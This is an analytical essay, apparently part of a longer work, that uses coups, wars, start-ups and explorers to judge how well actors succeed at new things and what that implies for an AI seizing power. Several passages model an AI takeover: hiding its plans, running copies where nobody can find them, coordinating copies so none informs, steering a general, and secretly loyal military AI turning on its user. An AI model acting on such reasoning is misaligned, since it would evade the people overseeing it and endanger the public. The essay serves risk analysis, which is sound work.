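Coup plotters who fail seldom get to try again, though Jerry Rawlings did in Ghana. An officer who expects prison or death if he fails has good reason to wait until success looks likely, whereas a founder can try even when it looks unlikely. This may be one reason coups succeed more often than new companies.

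## Do people succeed at new things by planning or by adjusting as they go?

Adjusting along the way helps people succeed at new things, but they do it well mainly when they already know what to look for, and only if their early mistakes don't ruin them. Founders, for example, can often change their product, prices or customers, or start another company. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that people succeed mainly by noticing and correcting mistakes, and that their original plans matter little. If that were true, an AI that planned brilliantly but adjusted poorly might not be very dangerous.

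### War plans and how armies change them

The saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy loosely paraphrases Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888. He wrote in 1871 that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He had already acted on this view in the war against France. In late August 1870 his armies were marching west towards Paris when he learned, partly from newspapers, that a French army was moving to relieve the fortress of Metz. He turned his troops north, and about a week later they trapped that army at Sedan and captured the French emperor.

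Moltke thought some planning was useful. His staff worked out in great detail which trains would take the army to the border, because that didn't depend on what the French did. He also warned that an army can hardly ever repair a mistake in its first deployment once the campaign is under way.

The historian Williamson Murray argues in *Military Adaptation in War* (2011) that most armies first try to make a war fit what they believed beforehand, and adjust only after heavy losses.

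Michael Doubler's *Busting the Bocage* (1988) describes a faster case. The Americans who landed in Normandy in June 1944 had trained hard for the beaches but very little for the farmland behind them, where thick hedges on earth banks enclosed small fields. A tank that climbed a bank exposed its thin underside to German gunners. Soldiers tried several remedies. The best known was welding steel teeth to the front of a tank so it could cut through the hedge. Some units also worked out how tanks, infantry and engineers could clear a field together. By late July, about three in five tanks in the American First Army had the teeth.

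This took seven weeks, and many people died. The Americans could withstand the delay and losses because ships kept bringing more men and tanks, and the Germans were too weak to drive them back into the sea. In 1940, France lost its whole campaign in about six weeks. Research on how armies adapt can easily leave out those that collapsed before they had time to adapt, an error called survivorship bias.

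### What experts do under pressure

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) studied people who have to decide within seconds. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, they interviewed 26 American fire commanders, who had 23 years of experience on average, about difficult incidents. They identified 156 moments when a commander could have chosen differently. The commanders had compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of these. In over 80%, they had recognised a familiar type of situation and done what usually works.

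In one case an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. He could adjust so quickly because he had seen enough house fires to notice that this one was unusual.

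The commanders relied less on recognition in the one fire that was new to them, which burned for almost a week at an oil pumping station. They used it for only 10 of the 22 decisions there, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. For the remaining 12 decisions at the station, they compared options, usually in a group, or devised new ones. Some decisions took hours, and the commanders eventually called in consultants.

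So experienced people seem to deliberate more when a situation is new, if they have time. But the evidence for this comes from a single fire. The interview method also has weaknesses, because the commanders were recalling events that were sometimes years old and often couldn't name an alternative until the interviewers suggested one.

Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for showing how intuition goes wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop reliable intuition only where events follow regular patterns, and only after long practice with quick, clear feedback. They think long-range political forecasting lacks this regularity, but war has enough of it, despite its uncertainty, because good moves reliably improve the odds.

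Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true.

Kahneman and Klein warn that people skilled at one task often feel just as confident about a related task at which they have no skill. An officer who commands soldiers well might therefore overrate his ability to lead a coup.

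### Teaching founders to test their ideas

A randomised trial can show whether a way of deciding causes success, which interviews can't. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports such a trial with 116 very young start-ups in Milan. All the founders received four months of free training in techniques such as interviewing customers and building a prototype. About half, chosen at random, also learned to use these techniques as a scientist would. They had to say why their idea should work, make predictions that could turn out false, and decide in advance what result would count against them.

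According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business support, 49% of the founders trained as scientists switched ideas at least once, compared with 21% of the others. They were also slightly more likely to give up within nine months (40% against 35%). They were no more likely to have earned revenue by then, but their average revenue was higher.

The difference in switching disappeared when Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, combined this trial with three more in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms. Founders trained to think like scientists made about as many major changes as the others. They were eight percentage points more likely to make exactly one, and four points less likely to make more than two. The clearest effect was that the training made founders about ten points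 more likely to give up.

Their firms also earned about €7,000 more on average. That figure is shaky, because many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million. Turin was the only place where the difference in revenue was statistically significant.

The training seems to have helped founders recognise weak projects sooner, rather than simply making them too pessimistic. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, checked this by following 382 founders from two of the trials for about five years. Experts rated the projects that the scientifically trained founders had abandoned no higher than those the other founders had abandoned. By the end of the five years, the other founders had given up more of their projects and turned a smaller share into companies.

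Coali and colleagues also cite an experiment in which this approach worked better than gathering evidence without a theory. This suggests planning makes people better at adjusting. Someone who has written down what she expects will notice sooner when it doesn't happen.

Giving up early is a useful correction for founders, who can do it at any time, but coup plotters can give up safely only before their first open move.

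### Explorers without local knowledge

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich doubts that people are good at working things out on the spot. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that humans thrive in so many environments because each generation inherits know-how that earlier ones built up. His evidence includes explorers who died in places where local people lived well.

Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north in 1860–61. On the way back, they and their companion John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek, the home of the Yandruwandha people. The three men tried to live on nardoo, a fern whose spore cases the Yandruwandha ground into flour. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha largely removed the danger by preparing it with water and heat, but the explorers copied only part of this. Burke and Wills grew weaker for weeks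 and died. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

The explorers had time and strong reason to adjust, but their feedback was misleading, as the typhoid doctor's was. While he was wasting away, Wills wrote in his diary that nardoo satisfied his appetite. The enzyme explanation came later, and exhaustion and other deficiencies may also have contributed to the deaths.

Henrich also discusses Sir John Franklin's 1845 Arctic expedition. All 129 men died after ice trapped their ships in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries. The four survivors of the Narváez expedition to Florida, by contrast, lived for years among local peoples.

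Henrich's cases are selected failures, and nobody has counted how many stranded parties survived. Ernest Shackleton and the 27 men who sailed with him on the *Endurance* all survived after ice crushed their ship off Antarctica in 1915, with no local people to learn from. But they had boats and stores, and several of them had been to the Antarctic before. Henrich's cases are good evidence that intelligent people can fail to solve a problem that others nearby have already solved, but weaker evidence about problems that nobody has solved.

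### Why retrying the parts may not save the whole

Even people who adjust well may not get enough chances. This is the main argument of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, the essay that uses the lost Mars Observer as an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for about two decades, published it on 4 May 2026.

Yudkowsky imagines French officials in 1929, as work begins on the Maginot Line, the fortifications along France's eastern border. Someone warns them that they will get only one try at the next war with Germany. They reply that there will be many battles, that losing one soldier won't lose the war, and that they will learn as they go. All of this is true, but the French command expected German troops to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes. The Germans got through faster, and by then France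 could not rebuild its defences.

Yudkowsky also gives a peaceful example. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but the company gets only one chance, because eventually the investors run out of money or the staff run out of hope. It is a fallacy of composition to assume that a whole venture can be repeated because its parts can. He also compares such ventures to gambler's ruin, in which a gambler who keeps staking everything eventually has nothing left to bet.

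The logic is sound, but whether an undertaking is one-shot depends on whose chances we count. The shoe company is finished, but its founder may start another. France recovered its independence because its allies fought on. A failed coup may end the plotters' chances but not those of other officers who share their aims.

The argument also leaves open how much people learn from the smaller tries, and several commenters objected on this point. One wrote that work on weaker AI systems could substantially change the chance of a catastrophe with stronger ones. Another defended the essay, saying the issue was always whether people learn enough from earlier tries, not whether they learn anything.

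### How many mistakes can an actor survive?

A venture's chance of survival depends on how many serious mistakes its plan contains and how likely each one is to be fatal. If a plan contains ten unnoticed serious mistakes, and each has a 20% chance of ending the venture when it comes to light, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Better planning could prevent five of the ten mistakes, which would raise the chance of surviving to 33%. Larger reserves could halve the risk that each mistake is fatal, which would raise it to 35%. Learning could raise it to 45% if surviving each mistake made the next one a quarter less likely to be fatal, so that the risk fell from 20% to 15% and then to about 11%.

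Even with learning, most of the danger comes early. About 45% of these actors would fail at one of their first four mistakes. Those who survived the first four would have an 81% chance of surviving the other six. People would probably admire the survivors as gifted improvisers, although they may just have been lucky at the start. Cortés may be an example, since the Tlaxcalans could have abandoned him after he fled Tenochtitlan.

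Coups succeed more often than insurgencies, even though coups are usually over within days and insurgencies typically last for years. If people succeeded mainly by adjusting as they go, we would expect the reverse, since insurgents have more time to adjust. The comparison is rough, because insurgents start out weaker, but it suggests that a strong starting position helps more than years of chances to adjust.

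A backup can make up for a poor decision. One of Klein's commanders had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a road sign on a motorway bridge. In less than a minute he rejected two standard pieces of equipment and chose a belt that firefighters use on ladders. The belt was too big for her and she slipped out of it, but a second crew on a ladder below caught her. He realised only afterwards that he could have used a rope.

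Any actor that relies on correcting its mistakes, human or AI, has to discover them in time, learn the right lesson, and have enough resources left to continue. An AI hiding a plan to seize power would have trouble discovering its mistakes in time, because it could not openly test how people would respond. Researchers disagree about how well AI systems can learn during a task. An AI whose operators would shut it down at the first sign of trouble could survive very few mistakes, but one with copies running where nobody could find them might survive many.

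## How much of a seizure of power rests on trust between people?

Much of a seizure of power depends on people's loyalties and expectations. Plotters have to trust one another to keep the plot secret, and then they need other officers to believe that they will win. A coup leader who makes a mistake may survive it if other officers stand by him. Officers who belong to the ruling elite succeed in about three quarters of their coup attempts, while other officers succeed in fewer than a third. The success rates of human beginners therefore partly reflect positions and relationships that an AI would lack. An AI might rely on people who have them, or do without them if governments handed enough of their work and weapons over to machines.

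### Why officers join a coup

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh asks why some coups succeed and others fail. He compiled a list of coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed officers in Ghana who had joined or resisted several of them.

Most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose in a coup. They wanted to end up on the winning side, and they felt responsible for their soldiers' lives. As Orbach (2017) explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Singh rejects the common views that a coup is a battle won by the more competent side or a violent election won by the side with more supporters.

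Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Suppose an officer gains 10 points from being on the winning side, loses 10 from being on the losing side, and gains 2 from supporting the side he prefers. If he has no preference, he does better by joining the coup once he thinks it has more than a 50% chance of success. If he prefers the government, that threshold rises only to 55%, so his politics matter only when the outcome looks close. When most officers reason like this, a widespread belief that a coup will succeed can make it succeed.

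Singh's best evidence against the battle view is the failed Soviet coup of August 1991. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, all the senior officers supported it. But Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and much of the army that the plotters were weak and their soldiers were deserting. The plotters became so unsure of their troops that they called off an attack on the parliament, and the coup collapsed.

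### The advantage of rank

Singh found that coups led by generals succeeded almost 70% of the time, compared with just over 40% for those led by majors and colonels and under 30% for those led by lower ranks (reported in Hale 2018, *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*). Singh argues that generals succeed more often because they have the connections and influence to convince other officers that the outcome is already settled.

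The gap is even wider when scholars sort plotters by political position instead of rank. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) covers 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Elite officers, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of ruling juntas, succeeded in 76% of their attempts, compared with 29% for all other officers. The familiar success rate of about one half is an average of these two rates.

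An officer's political position doesn't always match his military rank. Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser was a political outsider when he led the Egyptian coup of 1952, although a general took part. By 1954 he was still a colonel but belonged to the junta, so his move against that same general counts as an elite coup.

These figures don't isolate the effect of trust. In *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, Sutton (2016) suggests that senior officers may win because they control more force. They have also served for longer, so practice could explain their success. And pushing aside a fellow junta member may be easier than overthrowing a whole regime. Still, majors and colonels directly command the fighting units, so they should do better than they do if soldiers and guns were all that mattered.

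Orbach accepts Singh's general theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight coups that Singh examined closely were in Ghana. In Japan in 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some generals sympathised with them. The coup was doomed once the emperor ordered the army to suppress it, because almost everyone regarded his word as final, and the plotters could not change that belief however well they managed everything else.

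Civilians affected the outcome of the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016. Only about 20% of the generals took part, according to the Washington Institute, and they hoped that enough others would follow. But President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was still free to address the country, crowds surrounded the tanks, and every major opposition party condemned the coup. *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed* (Aslan, 2020) examines this attempt and three earlier ones that also bypassed the top commanders. Only the 1960 coup succeeded, and Aslan finds that the coordination theory explains the difference well.

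### Opinions that people hide

Expectations are hard to read because people often hide what they think of their government. In the model in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), each person choosing a side in public weighs the reward or punishment for taking that side, which depends on how many others have taken it, against the discomfort of pretending. Someone who dislikes the government will therefore keep quiet until the opposition looks large enough.

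In a group of ten people who all dislike their government, one might protest whatever happens, another might join once one person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on until all ten are in the street. If the second person needed two companions instead of one, the first protester would stay alone and the government would look secure. The two groups differ only in how cautious one person is, which nobody can see beforehand.

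Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fell 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great revolution, which began within weeks. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) gives the same explanation for the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe in 1989.

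Kuran's theory is hard to test, because people who say afterwards that they always hated the old regime may also be hiding their real opinions. But if he is right, even people who have lived in a country all their lives can't reliably predict when it will revolt. That reduces the advantage of human insiders over an AI, at least in mass uprisings. An AI that many people confided in might even have better information about their private opinions than a politician does, but it might still be unable to predict how they would act in a crisis, since they may not know themselves.

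### The ties that hold plotters and rebels together

Plotters also risk someone informing on them, so small differences in trust matter a great deal when a plan needs many people. Suppose they approach 20 people, each of whom independently has a 3% chance of going to the authorities. The chance that nobody does is 0.97^20, or about 54%. If they approach people they know less well, and the risk is 15% each, the chance that nobody informs falls to about 4%.

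The sociologist Charles Tilly studied relationships that can bear this kind of risk. In *Trust and Rule* (2005), he describes trust networks, whose members stake something important on one another's conduct, so that one person's betrayal or mistake can hurt them all. His examples include families, religious sects and long-distance traders. Tilly was mainly interested in how these networks deal with rulers, not in coups, but his idea helps explain why a plotter can't simply replace old comrades with hired strangers.

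The political scientist Paul Staniland found that insurgent groups also depend on older ties. His *Organizing Insurgency* (2012) compares groups in Indian-controlled Kashmir that received substantial money and training from Pakistan. They differed widely in discipline, which he traces to the social networks each group grew from.

His book *Networks of Rebellion* (2014) distinguishes ties among a group's leaders from ties between the leaders and local communities. The Jammu and Kashmir Liberation Front began among middle-class intellectuals who were close to one another but had few ties to the countryside, and it suffered badly when India removed its leaders. Hizbul Mujahideen, which grew out of an established political movement with local roots, coped better with losing leaders. India defeated it by cutting its ties to the communities that supported it.

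Both groups lost, so strong ties don't guarantee victory. Idean Salehyan makes a similar point in McAllister, Christia and colleagues' collection of reviews, *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 16* (2015). He finds Staniland's book convincing on how groups organise, but says it doesn't thoroughly examine how wars end. In his reply, Staniland concedes this and adds that the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka don't seem to fit his account of how groups with weak local ties build stronger ones.

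### How governments guard against coups

Rulers who fear a coup try to make such trust difficult. *Coup-Proofing* (1999), by the RAND analyst James Quinlivan, describes how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria gave sensitive posts to relatives and to members of their own ethnic or religious group. They also built a second armed force to balance the regular army, and set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another. An officer in such a country can't easily tell whom to trust, or which forces would resist a coup.

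Later research suggests that these measures help to defeat coups but can also provoke them. In *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), Erica De Bruin studied security forces in 110 countries and found that coups were more likely to fail where rulers had balanced the army with other armed forces. But officers attempted coups about as often in those countries as elsewhere, and creating a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year, probably because the army resented it.

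Rulers also remove potential rivals, but a purge can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, Sudduth argues that dictators purge rivals when they are temporarily unable to strike back, such as just after a successful coup, rather than when a coup seems most likely.

All these defences target people, so they would hinder an AI that needed officers to act for it but offer little protection against one that didn't.

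### What an AI would lack

A colonel planning his first coup already has experience in the army, colleagues who know him, and soldiers who are used to obeying him. Most of the human first-timers in the coup data had similar advantages, so their success rate reflects their standing as well as their skill.

An AI has no rank, no comrades and no shared past with the people whose cooperation it would need. A sceptic can therefore accept that about half of coups succeed and still deny that an AI as clever as the successful plotters would do as well. This objection applies however well the AI learns, because even a newcomer who understood an army perfectly would have no authority in it.

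It is hard to say how much lower the AI's chances would be. Even the officers who succeeded only 29% of the time had uniforms, comrades and usually some troops. Terrorist groups, which start without a position in the state, do far worse, but they also have far less force. A newcomer can find allies among strangers, as Cortés did, but he had soldiers to offer them.

### Borrowed standing and copies

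One reply is that an AI could act through people who already have standing. Singh's theory partly supports this, because it implies that officers can back a coup they expect to succeed without liking or trusting the force behind it. A general who took an AI's advice would still have his rank, and his colleagues might not know or care where his ideas came from.

But the general would be seizing power for himself. Afterwards he would command the army, and the AI would have only as much influence as he allowed it. Unless he depended on the AI too heavily to discard it, it would need some way to stop him from doing so. He could also report the AI before the attempt, and a general has more to lose than most people if a plot fails. An AI that hid its aims from him would avoid that risk, but it would then have to steer someone whose aims were different.

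Another reply is that copies of one AI system might rely on each other without a shared past. If 20 people each have an independent 3% chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is about 46%. For 20 identical copies, it might be close to 3%, because they would probably all make the same choice, an advantage no human conspiracy has had.

The similarity between copies has drawbacks too. If one copy misjudged something, the others probably would as well, and investigators who caught one could learn a lot about the rest. Copies with different instructions or information might also disagree, and a copy that wanted power for itself would have no reason to help another copy get it. Most importantly, copies can't win over the people who hold the weapons just by trusting each other.

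### If machines replace the people

That last difficulty would shrink if the weapons no longer needed people to operate them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in the Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could greatly reduce a human plotter's need for other people's cooperation. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and their reluctance to follow illegal orders limits what he can do. If AI systems replaced them and obeyed one person, that limit would disappear.

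The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems openly loyal to a leader, AI systems secretly loyal to someone while appearing to serve everyone, and a few people having sole access to far better AI than anyone else. The first two matter most if governments and armies come to rely on AI. Seizing power would not require a fully automated army, because small forces have often won when others stayed out of the way. The paper notes that only ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. However, they were acting for Jerry Rawlings, who had already ruled the country once, so the case also shows how much a leader's standing can help.

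Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, so their argument doesn't show that an AI of human ability would be enough. Three of the four ways they describe of using military AI in a coup also require armies to have already handed real control to machines. The exception is a force built in secret, and they think AI could help with conventional coups too. They expect military rivalry to push armies towards handing over control, but acknowledge that armies will be cautious and will test what they buy. They also admit that it may be unclear beforehand whether a military AI would obey an order to take part in a coup, in which case a plotter would face much the same uncertainty about his machines as plotters now face about their fellow officers.

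Governments could also adapt the old defences. The paper recommends that they buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. This resembles the parallel armies that Quinlivan described. It would work only if the systems were independent, because if the same AI had helped design all of them, they might share a hidden loyalty or weakness.

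Davidson and colleagues worry most about coups by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, all of whom already hold positions of authority. Their paper therefore gives reasons to think that AI could replace a leader's followers, but it doesn't explain how an AI without such a position would get one. An AI acting for itself might get one from such a leader, because anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the means of doing so. Davidson and colleagues warn that an AI with hidden aims might help with a coup and later take power from the person it had helped.

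## How far can these success rates be believed?

The success rates for coups and wars are fairly reliable counts of how open attempts ended, but poor measures of how well people cope with new situations. They leave out most plots that never became open attempts, and they depend as much on the defenders' ability as on the attackers'. Including the plots historians have found lowers the success rate of coups from about half to between 20% and 40%.

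### Learning from the survivors

Companies that fail disappear, so anyone who studies existing companies sees mostly those that did well. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), the management scholar Jerker Denrell shows that this can make a risky practice look profitable when it isn't. Suppose 100 firms play it safe and earn $5 million each. Another 100 gamble, and half of them earn $15 million while the other half lose $5 million and close. Both groups average $5 million, but someone who looks only at surviving firms sees gamblers earning three times as much as cautious firms.

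In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), Denrell adds that people call the same behaviour visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't, although chance has a large influence on how well firms do. Readers who know about Cortés but not about the expeditions that failed in Florida can easily make this mistake.

Survivorship bias distorts the success rates in the main datasets less than it distorts stories about why people succeed, because the datasets include failures too. The bias skews the rates only if failures go unrecorded more often than successes.

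### Plots that nobody recorded

In the Cline Center's data, 54% of open coup attempts succeeded. The rate falls to 41% if the 281 known conspiracies count as failures. If another 1,000 plots had failed without being discovered, the rate would be 472 out of 2,161, or 22%.

The figure of 1,000 is a supposition, but some evidence supports a number of that size. Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023), in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, point out that coup datasets rely mostly on Western news sources. They searched more widely for coups and plots in Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia between 1949 and 1968, using Arabic newspapers, memoirs, regional histories and declassified British and American documents. They found 40 plots or rumours of plots, compared with six in the Cline list. They found hardly any new open attempts, because existing datasets already included all 13 successful coups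 and most of the failed ones.

A Cline Center list from about the same time had 205 conspiracies worldwide. If its compilers had missed the same proportion everywhere, the true number would be about 1,370, nearly 1,100 more than they list today. This estimate is rough. It could be too high, because some of the 40 were only rumours and governments sometimes invent plots. But Ben Hammou and colleagues think Western newspapers paid more attention to these three countries than to many others, so the list may have missed a larger share elsewhere. Even their search could not find plots that officers dropped without telling anyone.

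One of the missing plots took place in Jordan in September 1951, after the assassination of King Abdullah. Prince Nayef, one of the king's sons, planned to take the throne with the help of the commander of the palace guard, but the authorities found out and dismissed the commander. He had held one of the best posts for a plotter, the same kind that Tchiani held when he took power in Niger. His failure does not lower any of the usual success rates, because his troops never moved.

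Counts of African coups give similar results. In *African military coups d'état, 1956–2001* (2003), Patrick McGowan lists 80 successful coups, 108 failed attempts and 139 reported plots south of the Sahara. His later *Coups and Conflict in West Africa, 1955-2004* lists 44 successes, 43 failures and at least 82 plots.

| Where and when | Open attempts | Plots stopped or dropped | Success rate of open attempts | Success rate if plots count as failures |
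|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world, 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 281 | 54% | 41% |
| Whole world, with 1,000 supposed extra plots | 880 | 1,281 | 54% | 22% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, 1956–2001 | 188 | 139 | 43% | 24% |
| West Africa, 1955–2004 | 87 | At least 82 | 51% | 26% at most |
| Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, 1949–1968 | 22 | 40 | 59% | 21% |

Some failed open attempts are probably missing too. Over the past two years the Cline researchers have added 29 successful coups and 56 failed ones to their list, so only about a third of the added attempts succeeded. But their broad definition includes events that other scholars rejected, which may partly explain the low success rate.

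The right rate depends on who is using it. Once tanks are approaching the palace, the ruler should assume the coup has about a 50% chance of succeeding. An officer deciding whether to start plotting should use the lower rate, because he could go to prison if anyone discovers the plot. But not every abandoned plot should count as a failure, since an officer who quietly gives up can try again later.

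### Attempts that looked promising

Success rates also suffer from a selection effect, because people attempt a coup or a war mainly when it looks promising. Zhu (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, describes a coup as a bet. If the plotter gains B by succeeding and loses C by failing, and his chance of success is p, he should act only if

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

If failure would be as bad for a plotter as success would be good, he needs a chance of success above 50% to justify acting. If failure would be three times as bad as success would be good, he needs more than 75%. But a plotter who expects to lose his post or his life anyway has less to lose by acting. If failure would be only a third as bad as success would be good, a chance above 25% is enough. Idi Amin may have reasoned this way in 1971, when he overthrew a Ugandan president who was trying to remove him from his command.

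Zhu assumes that B and C are roughly equal, which gives a threshold of 50%, and suggests that the actual success rate of about 50% fits this fairly well. But the threshold is the lowest chance at which plotters should act, so their average success rate should be higher. If they acted only when their true chance was above 50%, and those chances were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, they would succeed 75% of the time. The lower actual rate suggests that many plotters overestimate their chances or accept poor odds. Zhu acknowledges that some are irrational or desperate.

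Selection may also explain why success rates differ so little between kinds of government. By Zhu's figures, there were about 17 coup attempts per 100 years of military rule and about two per 100 years of democracy. But 48% of attempts against military governments succeeded, compared with 52% of those against democracies. If coups are harder in a democracy, officers there may wait for a rare opportunity, so the few attempts they make succeed about as often. The success rate would then be a poor measure of how hard coups are. However, Zhu's statistical test for this kind of selection was inconclusive.

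The danger of a coup and the success rate of coup attempts can move in opposite directions. Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) suggests that generous military spending makes soldiers less willing to attempt a coup but better able to carry one out. A government that spent more on its army might therefore face fewer attempts, each more likely to succeed.

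Selection can also push success rates down. Eisenberg and Farber (1996), in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, note that fewer than 10% of people harmed by medical malpractice or faulty products take legal action. They argue that those who do sue are unusually willing to bear the cost and stress, and so will sue even with a weak case. They expected this effect to be stronger among individuals, who differ widely in how much they mind a legal fight, than among companies, which mostly care about money. In more than 200,000 American federal lawsuits, individual plaintiffs did win less often than corporate ones. The officers who attempt coups may likewise be the most reckless rather than those with the best chances.

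Some leaders may also start wars for reasons other than winning, such as rallying voters. Lindley and Schildkraut argue that victory would usually serve those purposes better than defeat, so they still assume that the side that starts a war is trying to win.

### Does the theory of lawsuits explain the 50% rate?

In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein proposed a theory of which legal disputes go to trial rather than settle. It predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of trials under certain conditions, so it might explain why about half of coups succeed. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains the theory.

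Imagine all accident cases arranged along a line by how careless the defendant was. The law sets a mark on the line. The plaintiff would win every case beyond the mark, and the defendant would win all the others. Neither side knows exactly where its own case lies, so each makes an estimate that contains some error. They go to trial only if

P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > (C − S) / J.

Here P<sub>p</sub> and P<sub>d</sub> are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the sum in dispute. If a trial costs $20,000 more than settling and $100,000 is in dispute, the two sides go to trial only if their estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points.

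Such large differences arise mainly in cases near the mark. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies on the mark, and the defendant thinks it lies one standard deviation (a typical error) below. The plaintiff's estimate of winning is 50% and the defendant's is 16%, so they go to trial. If the plaintiff instead places the case two standard deviations below the mark and the defendant places it three below, their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%, and they settle. The cases that reach trial are therefore mostly close ones. As both sides' estimates become more accurate, the cases that still reach trial lie closer to the mark, with about half on each side, so plaintiffs win about half of them wherever the law has set the mark.

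This prediction holds only if both sides have the same amount at stake. Klerman and Lee find only modest evidence for it, and most studies find that plaintiffs do not win 50% of trials. The best support comes from Joel Waldfogel, who found that plaintiffs' win rate was close to 50% where only about one case in ten went to trial, but often far from it where trials were common. In models where one side knows more than the other, any win rate is possible.

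Priest and Klein's more basic claim, that trials are not a random sample of disputes, has held up well. Experts who reviewed malpractice claim files found that 10% of claims involving a medical error had gone to trial, compared with 23% of the others.

Coups resemble trials in that hopeless cases seldom lead to a fight. A plotter with no chance usually gives up, and a ruler with no chance may leave before anyone moves against him. But plotters can't offer the ruler a settlement without revealing the plot, and both sides hide their strength, so both probably judge their chances poorly. If a president resigns as the tanks approach, scholars count that as a successful coup, but trial statistics exclude lawsuits that settle.

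Elite officers succeed far more often than other officers, and every Venezuelan attempt on Powell and Thyne's list failed. These differences also count against Priest and Klein's theory, which implies that the success rate of every group of plotters should move towards 50%. The overall rate near 50% is more likely to come from mixing strong and weak plotters than from the process they describe.

Wars fit the theory somewhat better, because governments can negotiate before they fight. In Wang and Ray's study of great-power wars, initiators won 56%, 52% and 53% of their wars in the first three centuries after 1495. But they won much more often in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, so the theory doesn't explain wars consistently either.

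### Winning shows relative strength

When one side must win and the other must lose, their average success rate is always 50%. In a chess tournament without draws, players win half their games on average, whether they are grandmasters or beginners.

In a simple model of a contest, a side with strength a has an a / (a + b) chance of winning against an opponent with strength b. Two equal sides each have a 50% chance, whether their strengths are both 10 or both 1,000. Doubling one side's strength raises its chance to 67% in both cases.

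The success rates for coup plotters and for those who start wars count only one side of each conflict, so they need not be 50%. But they still measure that side's strength relative to its opponents, including any advantage from surprise. A first-time plotter may win because he copes well with an unfamiliar situation, or because the ruler copes even worse. The success rate of coups therefore shows that people can win without much practice when their opponents are also unprepared or weak, but not that people are competent without practice.

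The 55% success rate of first rocket flights is better evidence of competence than a similar success rate for coups, because rocket engineers have to solve a fixed physical problem and can't succeed through an opponent's blunder. However, it is evidence about a different kind of task.

An AI seeking power would face people, and perhaps other AI systems, trying to stop it. Its chance of success would depend on their ability as well as its own, so even complete and accurate data on human success rates could not establish a fixed level of ability at which an AI becomes dangerous.

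### Which past cases resemble an AI's attempt?

The reference class problem is especially hard for an AI's bid for power. The class that fits best, AI takeovers, has no past cases, and the other possible classes have very different success rates. An AI that ran inside a government's computer systems might resemble a coup plotter, but it is unclear whether it would be more like an elite officer or a junior one. If it ran on stolen servers, it would be more like a terrorist group, and only 4% of the groups that Jones and Libicki studied had ended in victory. An attempt to control the whole world might belong with Lebow's nine biggest wars, eight of which the initiators lost. Someone who thought of a takeover as an invention could choose anything from drug projects (7%) to first nuclear tests (seven out of eight).

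In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that part of the puzzle disappears if we accept that every probability depends on what we take as given. A plotter's chance of success given that he is a general and his chance given that he lives in Venezuela are different quantities, and neither is his one true chance. But Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell us which one to rely on when making a decision.

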